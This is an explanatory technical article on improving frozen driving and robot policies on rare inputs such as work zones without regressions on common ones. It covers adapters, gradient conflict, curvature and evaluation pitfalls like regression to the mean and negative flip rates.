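# Improving a frozen neural policy on rare inputs without making it worse on common ones

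## Policies that work on most inputs and fail on a few

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a model that maps what an agent observes to its next action. A driving policy, for example, takes in camera images and the car's speed and returns the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. The driving policy ReCogDrive handles ordinary roads well, but *CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a recorded street scene in which the policy plans a path into a temporary work zone, where the car would have crashed.

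Many models of this kind fail in work zones, where lane markings and permanent signs are missing or misleading and cones mark the drivable path in a different arrangement at each site. The models can often detect the cones, but *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they have not learned to use them in planning, so they fall back on cues from routine driving. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on ROADWork, a dataset of drives through work zones, and reported that mainstream models failed to produce a correct path in 68% of cases. For one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, the error at the last planned point was about 2.7 times its error on nuScenes, a dataset of normal driving. The two datasets differ in more than the cones, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the effect of work zones.

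A policy with a good average record can still fail on rare inputs. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On a single day in May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, records that Waymo restricted freeway driving for about five weeks and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

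Waymo responded by releasing new software to the whole fleet, so the episode is not evidence for or against the methods discussed below. The new software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. A false detection would slow a car on an open freeway, so a fix for rare inputs would also change the car's behavior on a common one.

### The terms

A rare case is an input from the small group on which a policy tends to fail, and a common case is an input from the large group that it handles well. An unusual junction that the policy handles well is not a rare case in this sense. A regression is a loss of performance on inputs that the policy handled well before someone tried to improve it. The goal is selective improvement, which means better performance on rare cases with no material regression on common ones.

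Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models trained further to output actions or trajectories. The original vision-language model, a large network pretrained on images and text, is called the backbone. Each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each input position, such as an image patch or a word of the instruction. Later layers use the hidden states of earlier ones, so a small change in an early layer can affect many later layers.

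A frozen policy is a trained policy whose original weights stay fixed during adaptation. An adapter is any small trainable part that engineers add to it. A soft prompt is a few learned vectors inserted among the model's input embeddings, which represent image patches and words. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds a trained low-rank matrix BA, the product of two thin matrices B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W, so the layer uses W + BA instead of W. A residual correction is a small learned change to the policy's output, so the robot executes the base action plus the correction.

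Adapters and soft prompts are small compared with the models they are added to. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, under 1% as many. The soft prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, averaged 7,168 numbers for a backbone model with eight billion.

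### Why freeze the backbone

Practitioners often avoid fixing a failure by collecting examples of it and retraining the whole model, and the plainest reason is the resources this takes. *Dejavu* (2025), which attaches a residual correction to a frozen VLA, says that continued training on a robot would require onboard compute and memory, frequent gradient updates, and careful management of old training data. Adapters are also small enough to store and send easily. In *Your Model Already Knows*, a trained soft prompt took up between 17.6 and 49.6 kilobytes, and the LoRA that matched its accuracy took 666 megabytes. Training memory does not shrink in the same proportion, because the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers, whose intermediate results take up most of the memory.

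Rare cases also provide little training data. The same study used ten labelled images per domain for its vision tasks and ten demonstrations per task for its robot. Its explanation for why such small prompts work is that ten images are enough to show a model what to attend to but far too few to estimate millions of weights. Its LoRA results fit this explanation, since doubling the rank from 64 to 128 lowered the detection score from 14.2 to 13.6. However, these were single runs in a setting where results varied by 20 to 28% between random seeds, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

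Sharing may matter more than either of these for a large fleet. If N deployments each need a slightly different policy, storing N full models of size S takes N × S, while storing one backbone and N adapters of size s takes S + N × s, which is far less when s is small (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). In *MotionServe*, Wen, Zhang and Yuan (2026) measured the saving for 96 robot policies on a single graphics processor. Weight memory fell by 97.6% with one VLA and by 91.1% with another. Replacing 96 backbones with one can save at most 99%, so the first figure is close to the limit. The second implies that each policy's own weights took up roughly 8% as much memory as a full model.

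A shared backbone also keeps deployments comparable. According to *Dejavu*, once the weights drift on one robot, it is hard to guarantee that another robot will behave the same way.

Finally, practitioners fear that further training will make a model forget what it learned earlier. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Actions as Language* that training a vision-language model on robot data often erodes its general understanding, though the experiments in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) suggest that the fear is sometimes exaggerated. Freezing also has a drawback. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) notes that a robot policy which keeps its vision-language model frozen and trains only a light action module cannot fully adapt its internal representations to control.

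### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose that rare cases make up 2% of a policy's inputs. An adapter raises success on them from 40% to 70%, which any engineer would be pleased with. Success on common cases slips from 95% to 94%. Over 10,000 inputs the count looks like this:

| | Inputs | Successes before | Successes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | 200 | 80 | 140 | +60 |
| Common cases | 9,800 | 9,310 | 9,212 | −98 |
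| All | 10,000 | 9,390 | 9,352 | −38 |

Success on rare cases rises by 30 percentage points and success on common cases falls by one, but common cases outnumber rare ones 49 to 1, so the overall success rate falls from 93.9% to 93.5%.

If rare cases are a share p of inputs, the gain on them raises the overall rate by p × (rare gain), and the regression on common cases lowers it by (1 − p) × (common loss). With p = 0.02 and a rare gain of 30 points, the two cancel when the common loss is 0.02 × 30 / 0.98, or about 0.6 points. If rare cases are one input in a thousand, the same gain offsets a common loss of only 0.03 points, and a test would need a very large sample of common cases to detect a loss that small.

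The adapter in the table can still be an improvement, because the overall rate treats all failures as equally bad. A car that enters a work zone at speed has done something much worse than a car that brakes a little late for a green light. If each rare failure counts as ten common ones, the 120 rare and 490 common failures before adaptation total 1,690, and the 60 rare and 588 common failures afterwards total 1,188. The adapter reduces this weighted total by 30%, even though the overall rate gets worse. It reduces the total whenever a rare failure is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a common one (98 added common failures divided by 60 avoided rare ones).

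The overall success rate can also rise while the policy gets worse on common inputs. If common-case success had fallen by half a point, the policy would have gained 60 successes on rare inputs and lost 49 on common ones, and the overall rate would have risen slightly to 94.0%. A team that tracked only that figure would ship the adapter without learning that the policy now fails on 49 more common inputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the new failures are. Some may well be dangerous, because mistakes on common roads can have serious consequences too, and assigning one weight to rare inputs and another to common ones doesn't capture this. At a minimum, the team should evaluate the two groups separately and state how much loss on one it would accept for a gain on the other.

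### Adapter off and adapter on

People often say that freezing "preserves" the original policy. The word covers two promises, and freezing keeps only one of them.

Adapter-off preservation means that the policy behaves exactly as before once someone switches the adapter off. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) writes the policy as f(x; θ, φ), where x is the input, θ the original weights and φ the adapter's parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites θ, but adapter training changes only φ, so removing φ from the computation restores the original function for every x. This guarantee needs no experiment, as long as the hardware and numerical precision stay the same and the original weights still exist somewhere. Engineers sometimes add a LoRA's product BA into the original weight matrix W before deployment to save time, and they should then keep a copy of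 W.

Adapter-on preservation means that the policy does no worse on common cases while the adapter is running. Freezing the policy's weights θ does not guarantee this, because the adapter's parameters φ also affect the output. Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues make this point in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) about embedding models, which turn text and images into vectors for search. A LoRA runs on every input, whether or not it is merged into the weights, so the model that users query differs from the original on every input. They criticize most work on frozen backbones for treating freezing as a way to save compute and offering no guarantee about behaviour.

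Both promises appear in *Your Model Already Knows*. Its soft prompts cause "zero forgetting" by construction, because nobody supplies the prompt on tasks outside its domain, which is adapter-off preservation. The robot experiments with the prompt on were less reassuring. The frozen policy opened a drawer in 30.0% of trials, and a soft prompt trained on ten demonstrations of the same task lowered that to 21.7%. Stopping the training early gave 45.0%. The drop from 30.0% to 21.7% amounts to five trials out of 60, so its size is uncertain, and a policy that succeeds 30% of the time does not handle its inputs well to begin with. Still, freezing every weight in the policy did not prevent the fully trained prompt from doing worse than no prompt.

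The confusion also affects comparisons between methods. The same study reports that the LoRA that matched its prompts on detection lost 35% of the backbone's accuracy at answering questions about images, while the prompts lost none. But the LoRA was on during those questions, and the prompt was absent. An unmerged LoRA also loses nothing when it is switched off, and serving systems of the kind Wen and colleagues describe already choose an adapter for each request. The 35% loss measures the effect of leaving that LoRA on, and doesn't show that a soft prompt would have done better if it had been left on too.

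Adapter-off preservation would be enough if it were always clear when to switch the adapter off. Sometimes it is clear. Tonmoy and colleagues add audio to a model that had no audio input, and their adapter runs only when the software is encoding a sound, so every text query gets the original model, bit for bit. A work zone is harder to separate from common inputs because it appears through the same cameras as the empty road a few seconds earlier, so the system has to distinguish the two. It can do this with a gate, which is a rule or classifier that decides on which inputs an adapter is active. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses a binary gate to turn a robot's residual correction on and off. If the gate wrongly opens on a common case, the system no longer runs the original policy alone, and the result depends on how the adapter behaves on inputs it was never meant to change.

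## Why a correction for rare inputs changes common ones

Training an adapter changes its parameters φ to reduce L_r, the loss on rare cases, which measures how far the policy's outputs are from the desired ones. The adapter uses the same φ on common cases, so their loss, L_c, changes too.

### One small training step

The gradient g_r lists how fast L_r rises as each parameter increases, and g_c does the same for L_c. A training step on rare cases changes the parameters from φ to φ − s·g_r, where s is the step size. For small s, this changes L_r by about −s(g_r·g_r) and L_c by about −s(g_c·g_r). The dot between two gradients is their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

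The rare-case loss falls because g_r·g_r is positive. The common-case loss also falls if g_c·g_r is positive, but rises if g_c·g_r is negative, which researchers call gradient conflict.

Suppose an adapter has two parameters, and the loss gradients are g_r = (3, 1) on rare cases and g_c = (−1, 2) on common ones. Then g_r·g_r = 10 and g_c·g_r = −3 + 2 = −1, so a small gradient descent step on the rare-case loss, with step size s, lowers that loss by about 10s and raises the common-case loss by about s. If rare cases are a share p of inputs, the average loss changes by about −10ps + (1 − p)s, so it falls only if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 2%, the step raises the average loss. The conflict comes only from the first parameter, which should go down for rare cases and up for common ones. Lowering only the second would reduce both losses. Some methods build on this by removing the conflicting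 component of the gradient.

*FairBranch* (2023) says negative transfer occurs when a model trained on several tasks is less accurate on one of them than a model trained on that task alone. This differs from gradient conflict because it is defined by results. It also differs from a regression, which occurs when the adapted policy does worse than the unadapted one.

### Gradient conflict in trained policies

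*DyGRO-VLA* (2026) measured gradient conflict in a similar setting, where several robot tasks share one residual head. The gradients of two "open" tasks pointed in similar directions, as did those of two "close" tasks, but the "open" gradients opposed the "close" ones. The researchers picked these four tasks for their contrast, so the result shows that conflict happens but not how often.

In *MorphAct*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using 65 simulated kitchen tasks and π0.5, a VLA already trained in the same simulator. Each time, they took one gradient step on 16 samples from one task, measured the loss on the other 64 tasks, and restored the original weights before the next step. All 260 steps lowered the loss on the samples they used, by 2.38% on average, but each also raised the loss on between 22 and 46 of the other tasks.

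Liu and colleagues conclude that the tasks make competing demands on the shared weights, but much of this pattern looks like chance. After a step on one task, the loss on a different task rose 8,310 times and fell 8,326 times, about as expected by chance. Even on fresh samples from the same task, it rose in 133 of 260 cases. If a step doesn't reliably help its own task, a rise on another task is poor evidence of conflict. The rises were also tiny, averaging 0.044% and never exceeding 0.80%. With larger batches, there was some sign that the task mattered. In the vision-language part of the model, gradients from different tasks opposed each other in 48% of comparisons, against 39% for two batches from the same task.

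Averaging gradients over more data should give a clearer signal. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) did this for a game-playing VLA that learned both to use menus and to act in the game world. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, two gradients from the same kind of data scored 0.20 higher than two from different kinds, and the gap was wider in the early layers. This shows a real difference between the two kinds of data, but a gap of this size does not by itself mean that their gradients oppose each other.

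Older work also gives reasons not to rely on gradient conflict to predict how training on one task will affect another. *ForkMerge* (2023) found no strong correlation between conflict and negative transfer, and transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found almost no correlation between the amount of conflict and how well a task generalised. However, *ATI-VLA* (2026) reports that reducing the conflict between a robot policy's prediction and action losses, from an average cosine of −0.29 to −0.09, improved the policy's performance. The inner product of two gradients describes how one step from one point affects training loss. Both gradients change over thousands of steps, so there is little reason to expect the initial inner product to predict success on new inputs.

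### A policy that is already good on common inputs

Usually, the policy handles common inputs well because training has already brought their loss, L_c, close to its minimum. Its gradient g_c is therefore close to zero, so the first-order term, which depends on g_c·g_r, nearly disappears and leaves the curvature term. If adaptation changes the parameters by Δ, L_c rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_c and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Doubling Δ roughly doubles the gain on rare inputs but quadruples the harm on common ones.

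*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this argument for networks that learn one task after another. Watts, Li and colleagues tested it in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) on a language model with 60 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on computer code. The quadratic estimate was accurate at small fine-tuning learning rates and usually overestimated the damage at higher ones. They also pretrained a second model with a method that favours flatter minima. At the same performance on code, its loss on the original data rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the standard model. Watts and colleagues changed all the weights and left adapters as an open question, so the argument is plausible for adapters on a robot policy, but this experiment doesn't test that case.

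The argument also depends on whether adaptation starts from the original policy. A low-rank adapter or a residual correction can start at zero, which leaves the policy unchanged until training begins. But inserting a soft prompt of random vectors changes the policy before any training, and that change may not be small.

When the average gradient over common inputs is zero, the gradients on individual inputs can still be large and cancel out. A small step then makes the policy better on some common inputs and worse on others. For example, a driving policy could get worse on wet roads and better on dry ones while its average performance on common roads stayed the same.

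Suppose rare cases made up a share q of the original training data and training reached the minimum of the average loss. Then the gradients on rare and common cases, g_r and g_c, satisfy q·g_r + (1 − q)·g_c = 0, so g_c = −g_r·q/(1 − q). They point in opposite directions, and when q is 2%, g_c is 1/49 as long as g_r. If rare cases are as frequent in deployment as in training, a small step that helps them cannot improve the average loss, because the first-order gain on rare cases cancels the first-order harm on common ones and the curvature term makes the total slightly worse. An adapter can still improve the average if rare cases are more frequent in deployment than in training, or if the original training stopped short of the minimum.

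### How far to train

Suppose that g_c is zero and let t be the distance that adaptation moves the parameters. Write the rare-case gain as a·t and the common-case harm as b·t²/2. With rare cases at a share p of inputs, the net gain is

p·a·t − (1 − p)·b·t²/2.

Its slope is p·a − (1 − p)·b·t, which reaches zero at

t = p·a / ((1 − p)·b).

Past this point, each further step loses more than it gains, and the net gain falls to zero at twice this distance. The table uses p = 0.02 and a = 10, with b = 0.204 so that the best distance is 1. Gains and losses are in percentage points.

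| Distance t | Rare-case gain | Common-case loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.03 | +0.075 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.63 | −0.80 |

Half the best distance provides three quarters of the possible net gain, and most tests would miss the harm to common cases. Four times the best distance improves rare cases much more but makes the policy worse overall. If a rare failure is as bad as w common ones, the best distance becomes w times longer, so a team that worries about crashes in work zones should train further than one that counts all failures equally.

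Small changes should therefore do almost no harm on common inputs, while long training on rare data should do more. Experiments with robots are broadly consistent with this. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a policy already trained on 117 simulated tasks, using about 45 demonstrations of a new one. Longer training made the policy worse on 20 of the earlier tasks, and eventually on the new task too. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning reached 93% success on new tasks, but success on old ones fell from 90.8% to 16.6%. The robot prompt that did better when training stopped early fits the same pattern.

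Yadav and colleagues also moved the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones. If the quadratic estimate holds, going halfway back removes three quarters of the harm and half the gain. Their merged policies did about as well as the original on earlier tasks, but when the merged weights were too close to the original, success on altered versions of the new task was near zero. A robot that moves its gripper only halfway to the right place can still fail every time, so the estimated gain a·t describes loss better than success rates.

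Factors other than distance also matter. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, trained a policy on its worst task in one group of tasks. This is very close to repairing a rare case. Ordinary fine-tuning raised success on that task from 25% to 90% but lowered average success on two other groups from 49% to 9%. Reinforcement learning with limits on each update reached 95% on the task and 39% on the other groups. Without those limits, it reached only 3% on the other groups, so reinforcement learning alone did not protect the earlier tasks.

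These results are more encouraging than those in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), which found that forgetting depended mainly on how well the model had learned the new data. Neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. But that study covered only conventional fine-tuning, and a different training method can reach the same performance with a less harmful change to the model.

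*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several predictors of forgetting in a small image classifier. The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and 71% in a similar test with language models. Measures of how far the classifier's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. The 58% came from a measure that weighted each parameter by its importance for the old task, a common stand-in for curvature. The quadratic account is therefore a good guide to small changes but a rough one after full fine-tuning.

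### Overlapping hidden states

The parameters alone don't explain why two particular inputs affect each other. For that it helps to look at one linear layer with weight matrix W. Let h be the hidden state that enters the layer, and let δ be the error signal, which describes how the loss would change if the layer's output changed. The gradient from one input is δhᵀ, so the inner product of the gradients from a rare and a common input is

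(δ_r·δ_c) × (h_r·h_c).

The first factor measures whether the two inputs need the same change in output, and the second measures how much their hidden states overlap. If the hidden states don't overlap, a step for one input has no effect on the other through this layer. If they overlap strongly, the step has a large effect on the other input, which can be good or bad depending on whether both need the same change.

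*The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) extends this to whole networks, where training on one input changes the prediction for another by an amount that depends on the inner product of their output gradients. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats this inner product as a measure of how similar the two inputs are to the model, which can differ from how similar they seem to a person.

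Overlap matters even when the policy is already correct on the common input. In that case δ_c is zero, so the loss doesn't change to first order, but the output does. The output starts where the loss is lowest and moves in proportion to the step, so the increase in loss grows with the square of the step.

Suppose the layer's output is the car's position across the lane, with h_r = (1, 0.2) and h_c = (1, −0.2). The large first entry might stand for an ordinary road in daylight, and the small second entry for whether cones are present. A gradient step changes the weights in proportion to h_r. Training that moves the path in the rare case one metre to the left therefore also moves the path in the common case 0.92 metres to the left.

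A better correction adds (0.5, 2.5) to the weights, which moves the rare-case path by one metre and leaves the common-case path unchanged. But this correction is 2.6 times as large and depends heavily on the second entry. On another common road, with hidden state (1, −0.6), it would move the car one metre to the right.

Nonlinear corrections have a similar limit. If a correction changes by at most K metres per unit of distance between hidden states, two inputs whose hidden states are a distance d apart receive corrections that differ by at most K × d. Moving one path by a metre without changing the other therefore requires K to be at least 1/d, which is large when the hidden states are close together. A small adapter trained on a few dozen frames is unlikely to learn such a sharp change in the right place. Zhu and colleagues found rare and common frames from the same road heavily intermixed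 in the hidden states of driving policies, and argue that these policies therefore face this problem.

*PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) shows that the old outputs stay exactly the same if a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔW·h = 0 for every old hidden state h at every layer. Common driving frames vary so much that few directions of weight change may satisfy this condition, and an engineer would need the old data to find them. Cosentino proves that if the condition holds only approximately, some permitted change still raises the old loss, by an amount that grows with the square of the change's size. This is a worst case, and ordinary training may never make that change.

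### When common inputs improve too

Overlap helps when the policy makes the same error on rare and common inputs. Suppose a driving policy brakes slightly late everywhere. This adds a few centimetres to its error on an open road but causes a collision in a work zone. The error signals from the two settings then point in the same direction, so training on the work zone also improves braking on the open road.

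Zhu and colleagues trained soft prompts on rare cases from four stretches of road. Training a separate prompt for each stretch reduced the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned and reference paths, by 11.7% on common frames from the same stretch. Training a single prompt for all four raised it by 5.0%. The shared prompt also reduced error on rare cases by only 9.8%, compared with 16.9% for the separate prompts, although it had four times as much training data. Zhu and colleagues argue that frames from one place share lanes and landmarks and benefit from related changes, while the four places need different changes.

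The 11.7% improvement also means that the policy had room to improve on those common frames. A policy that already does well on common inputs would benefit less from sharing, so a method that looks harmless when tested on a weak policy could still make a stronger one worse.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that forgetting was most severe for tasks of intermediate similarity. The product above suggests that this happens because such tasks can share hidden states but need different outputs, whereas very different tasks barely overlap and nearly identical ones need the same changes.

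Research on classifiers has studied the same trade-off using worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of inputs a model handles worst. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a model, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. This improved worst-group accuracy on four datasets, but average accuracy was, on average, 4.2% below the best method's. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) derives a similar trade-off for a simplified model, in which a weighting that reduces error on the worst group increases it on the majority.

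The size of the tradeoff between rare and common inputs varies, though. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) retrained only the final layer of its classifiers and kept the earlier layers frozen. Average accuracy hardly changed across settings where worst-group accuracy varied substantially. This is encouraging for frozen policies, but a final layer can treat two groups differently only if the frozen layers give them different hidden states.

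## Measuring gains on rare inputs and losses on common ones

To show selective improvement, a team has to measure a gain on rare inputs and rule out a material loss on common ones. Even when every test runs correctly, the way the team sorts inputs into these two groups can alone create an apparent gain or loss.

### Choosing the rare cases

People can label inputs without looking at how the policy performed on them. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui et al., 2026) inserted 50 kinds of obstacle into 29 driving scenes, and three reviewers independently listed the acceptable actions for each image. Their lists matched exactly for 78.5% of the images, and they settled the rest by discussion. Labels like these may pick out inputs that the policy already handles well.

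The unadapted policy's own errors show more directly where it fails. Some teams combine these errors with flags from an outside model. Zhu and colleagues, for example, counted a stretch of driving as challenging only if an outside model had flagged it and the unadapted policy's error there was more than 0.5 m above the route's average.

A drawback of selecting inputs by error is that the error on a single input can vary from run to run. Many policies sample their actions at random, and Jiang, Tan and colleagues found in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) that simulated robot trials do not repeat exactly. An input with a high error may be hard, or the policy may have been unlucky on that run. The bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so the average error of the selected inputs falls on the next run, an effect called regression to the mean.

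The size of the fall depends on how much of the variation between inputs is noise. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define the reliability of a measurement as

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of the inputs' true average errors and σ² is the variance of the noise. If errors are roughly normally distributed, a group picked for being d metres worse than average will be about ρ × d metres worse on a rerun.

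Suppose a policy's average error is 1.2 m and half the variance is noise, so ρ = 0.5. A team labels the worst fifth of inputs as rare, and these average 1.0 m above the mean. It then runs the same policy again with no adapter:

| Group | Error when selected | Error on rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (20%) | 2.20 m | 1.70 m | −0.50 m |
| Common (80%) | 0.95 m | 1.075 m | +0.125 m |
| All | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | 0 |

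Error falls by 23% on the rare group and rises by 13% on the common group, even though the policy has not changed. An adapter that did nothing would therefore appear to help rare cases and harm common ones. When groups are chosen this way, a measured gain on rare cases is probably too high. If the measurement shows no loss on common cases, the true result there is, if anything, better than measured.

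A reliability of one half is plausible. Li and Ni tested how well a single prompt wording and order of answer options measured the difficulty of benchmark questions for language models, and found a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. Driving errors may be more or less noisy, so a team should measure the reliability for its own policy.

### When the policy is deterministic

Some policies always return the same plan for the same recorded frame. Rerunning such a policy would show no regression to the mean, but comparing it with an adapted policy still could, because the effect occurs whenever two sets of errors are imperfectly correlated.

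*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* explains this with Francis Galton's example of parents' and children's heights. The slope of the line that predicts Y from X is r × SD_Y / SD_X, where r is their correlation and SD is the standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 inches for children, the slope is 0.7. For a parent 2 inches (one standard deviation) above average, the line predicts a child 1.4 inches (half a standard deviation) above average.

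Suppose an adapter leaves the average error and its spread unchanged but changes which inputs produce large errors, so that the adapted and unadapted errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the team picks inputs on which the unadapted policy's error was 1.0 m above average, the adapted policy's error on them will be only 0.8 m above average. This looks like a gain of 0.2 m, but the adapted policy does worse on other inputs that the team didn't pick. If the team instead picked the inputs on which the adapted policy did worst, the unadapted policy would look better.

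Run-to-run noise adds to the effect. If each set of errors has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the apparent gain grows to 0.6 m.

### Controls

Health researchers face the same problem when they enrol the patients with the highest costs in a programme and see their costs fall. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends a comparison with a period without the intervention or with a control group. Similarly, if the policy is noisy, the team can choose the rare cases on one run and measure the unadapted policy on another. If the policy is deterministic, the team can train a sham adapter of the same size on randomly chosen inputs. They can then estimate the selection effect by subtracting the sham's gain on all inputs from its gain on the selected rare cases.

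One control run may not be enough to estimate the effect of chance. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, evaluated a frozen language model twice on competition mathematics, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second evaluation, the model solved 7 (28%) of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first. Across 110 such comparisons, the rate was 17.6%, so a team that had run only the first comparison would have overestimated the effect of chance by more than half.

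Averaging several runs before selecting inputs also helps. The reliability of an average over K runs is Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), so four runs raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. Better still, the team could avoid selecting inputs by their test errors by finding the difficult junctions or types of obstacle on separate data, then testing the policy on every frame that contains them.

When several adapters are tested on the same fixed set of rare and common cases, comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing any one of them with the unadapted policy, because the selection of cases affects all of their results. But it usually inflates the gain more for adapters that change the policy more, because their errors are less correlated with the original policy's.

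### Counting newly broken inputs

Even with well-chosen groups, an average can hide new failures. Suppose the policy succeeds on 9,310 of 9,800 common inputs both before and after adaptation. These may be the same 9,310 inputs, or adaptation may have fixed 300 failures and introduced 300 new ones.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied this problem in image classifiers that a company replaces with newer versions. They called an input that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and the reverse a positive flip. The negative flip rate is

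NFR = (number of inputs right before and wrong after) / (number of all test inputs).

In the example above it is 300 / 9,800, or 3.1%. The success rate falls by the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so an unchanged success rate shows only that the two flip rates are equal.

Yan and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of test images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of test images without changing overall accuracy.

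An adapter starts from the original policy, so it should cause fewer flips than training a new model from scratch, but it can still cause many. Xu and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter on a language model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on a test set of 1,163 problems, but the model lost the ability to solve 106 of them. A frozen model put through the same procedure typically lost 8. They had chosen problems that the model solved about half the time, which makes losses easier to find, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary problems.

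The frozen policy must also be compared with itself because noise creates flips even without adaptation. If a policy succeeds on a given input with probability q, two independent runs produce a negative flip with probability q(1 − q). A policy with a 95% chance of success on every input would therefore have a negative flip rate of 4.75% against itself. A policy that always succeeds on 95% of inputs and always fails on the rest would have a rate of zero. Both have the same average success rate, so repeated runs of the unadapted policy are needed to tell which case applies.

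Researchers still use the negative flip rate for models that answer questions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits it while training a model to decline questions it cannot answer about images. The nearest equivalent for robot policies is in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks and counts how often a policy succeeds in a static scene but fails once the scene changes. This compares one policy under two conditions. Running each case with an adapter off and then on would instead show how often the adapter turns a success into a failure.

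Reports on improved robot policies often break down losses by task or type of input. *ChunkTrust* (2026), which changes how many planned actions a robot carries out before it plans again, raised average success from 56.7% to 63.5% over 50 simulated tasks, but success fell on nine of them. *FAVR* (2026) trained an adapter for a frozen vision-language-action model that raised success from 87.12% to 90.04% on one benchmark. On another, success improved most when the camera angle or instruction changed and fell by 0.63 points under sensor noise. These breakdowns are much more informative than an overall average, but a task's success rate can stay level even when some episodes that used to succeed now fail and others that used to fail now succeed.

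Open-loop driving tests measure distance error rather than success or failure, so there are no flips between the two to count. A team could set a threshold in advance, such as half a metre, and count the common frames where the error rises by more than that.

### Sample size

Losses on common cases are hard to detect because they are usually small. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, a team needs about

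n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent episodes for each version of the policy. For a fall from 95% to 94%, this is about 8,150 episodes with the adapter off and as many again with it on.

Tests on physical robots are far smaller. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives 10 or 50 trials as typical, and some tests of residual corrections used 12. If a policy succeeds in all 12 trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. A test this small can reveal a large gain on rare cases but gives almost no information about a one-point loss on common ones.

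Testing both versions on the same starting conditions can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Only inputs on which the versions disagree then help measure the difference, and McNemar's test compares the negative and positive flips among them. If the policy has 2% negative flips and 1% positive ones, about 2,350 pairs are enough to detect the one-point loss. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives 57 pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference, which is few enough to run on a physical robot.

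The formulas assume independent episodes, but neighbouring frames from one drive are very similar. If each route supplies m frames whose outcomes have a correlation c, the effective sample size is the number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1)c. With 14 frames per route and a correlation of 0.5, 8,150 frames give about as much information as 1,090 independent ones. *CoLT-Drive* has 3,536 test images from 29 scenes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating a whole run as the unit when a robot does several jobs without a reset, since each job depends on how the last one ended. The *ChunkTrust* analysis resampled whole tasks and found a 95% interval of 3.75 to 9.95 points for its 6.8-point gain.

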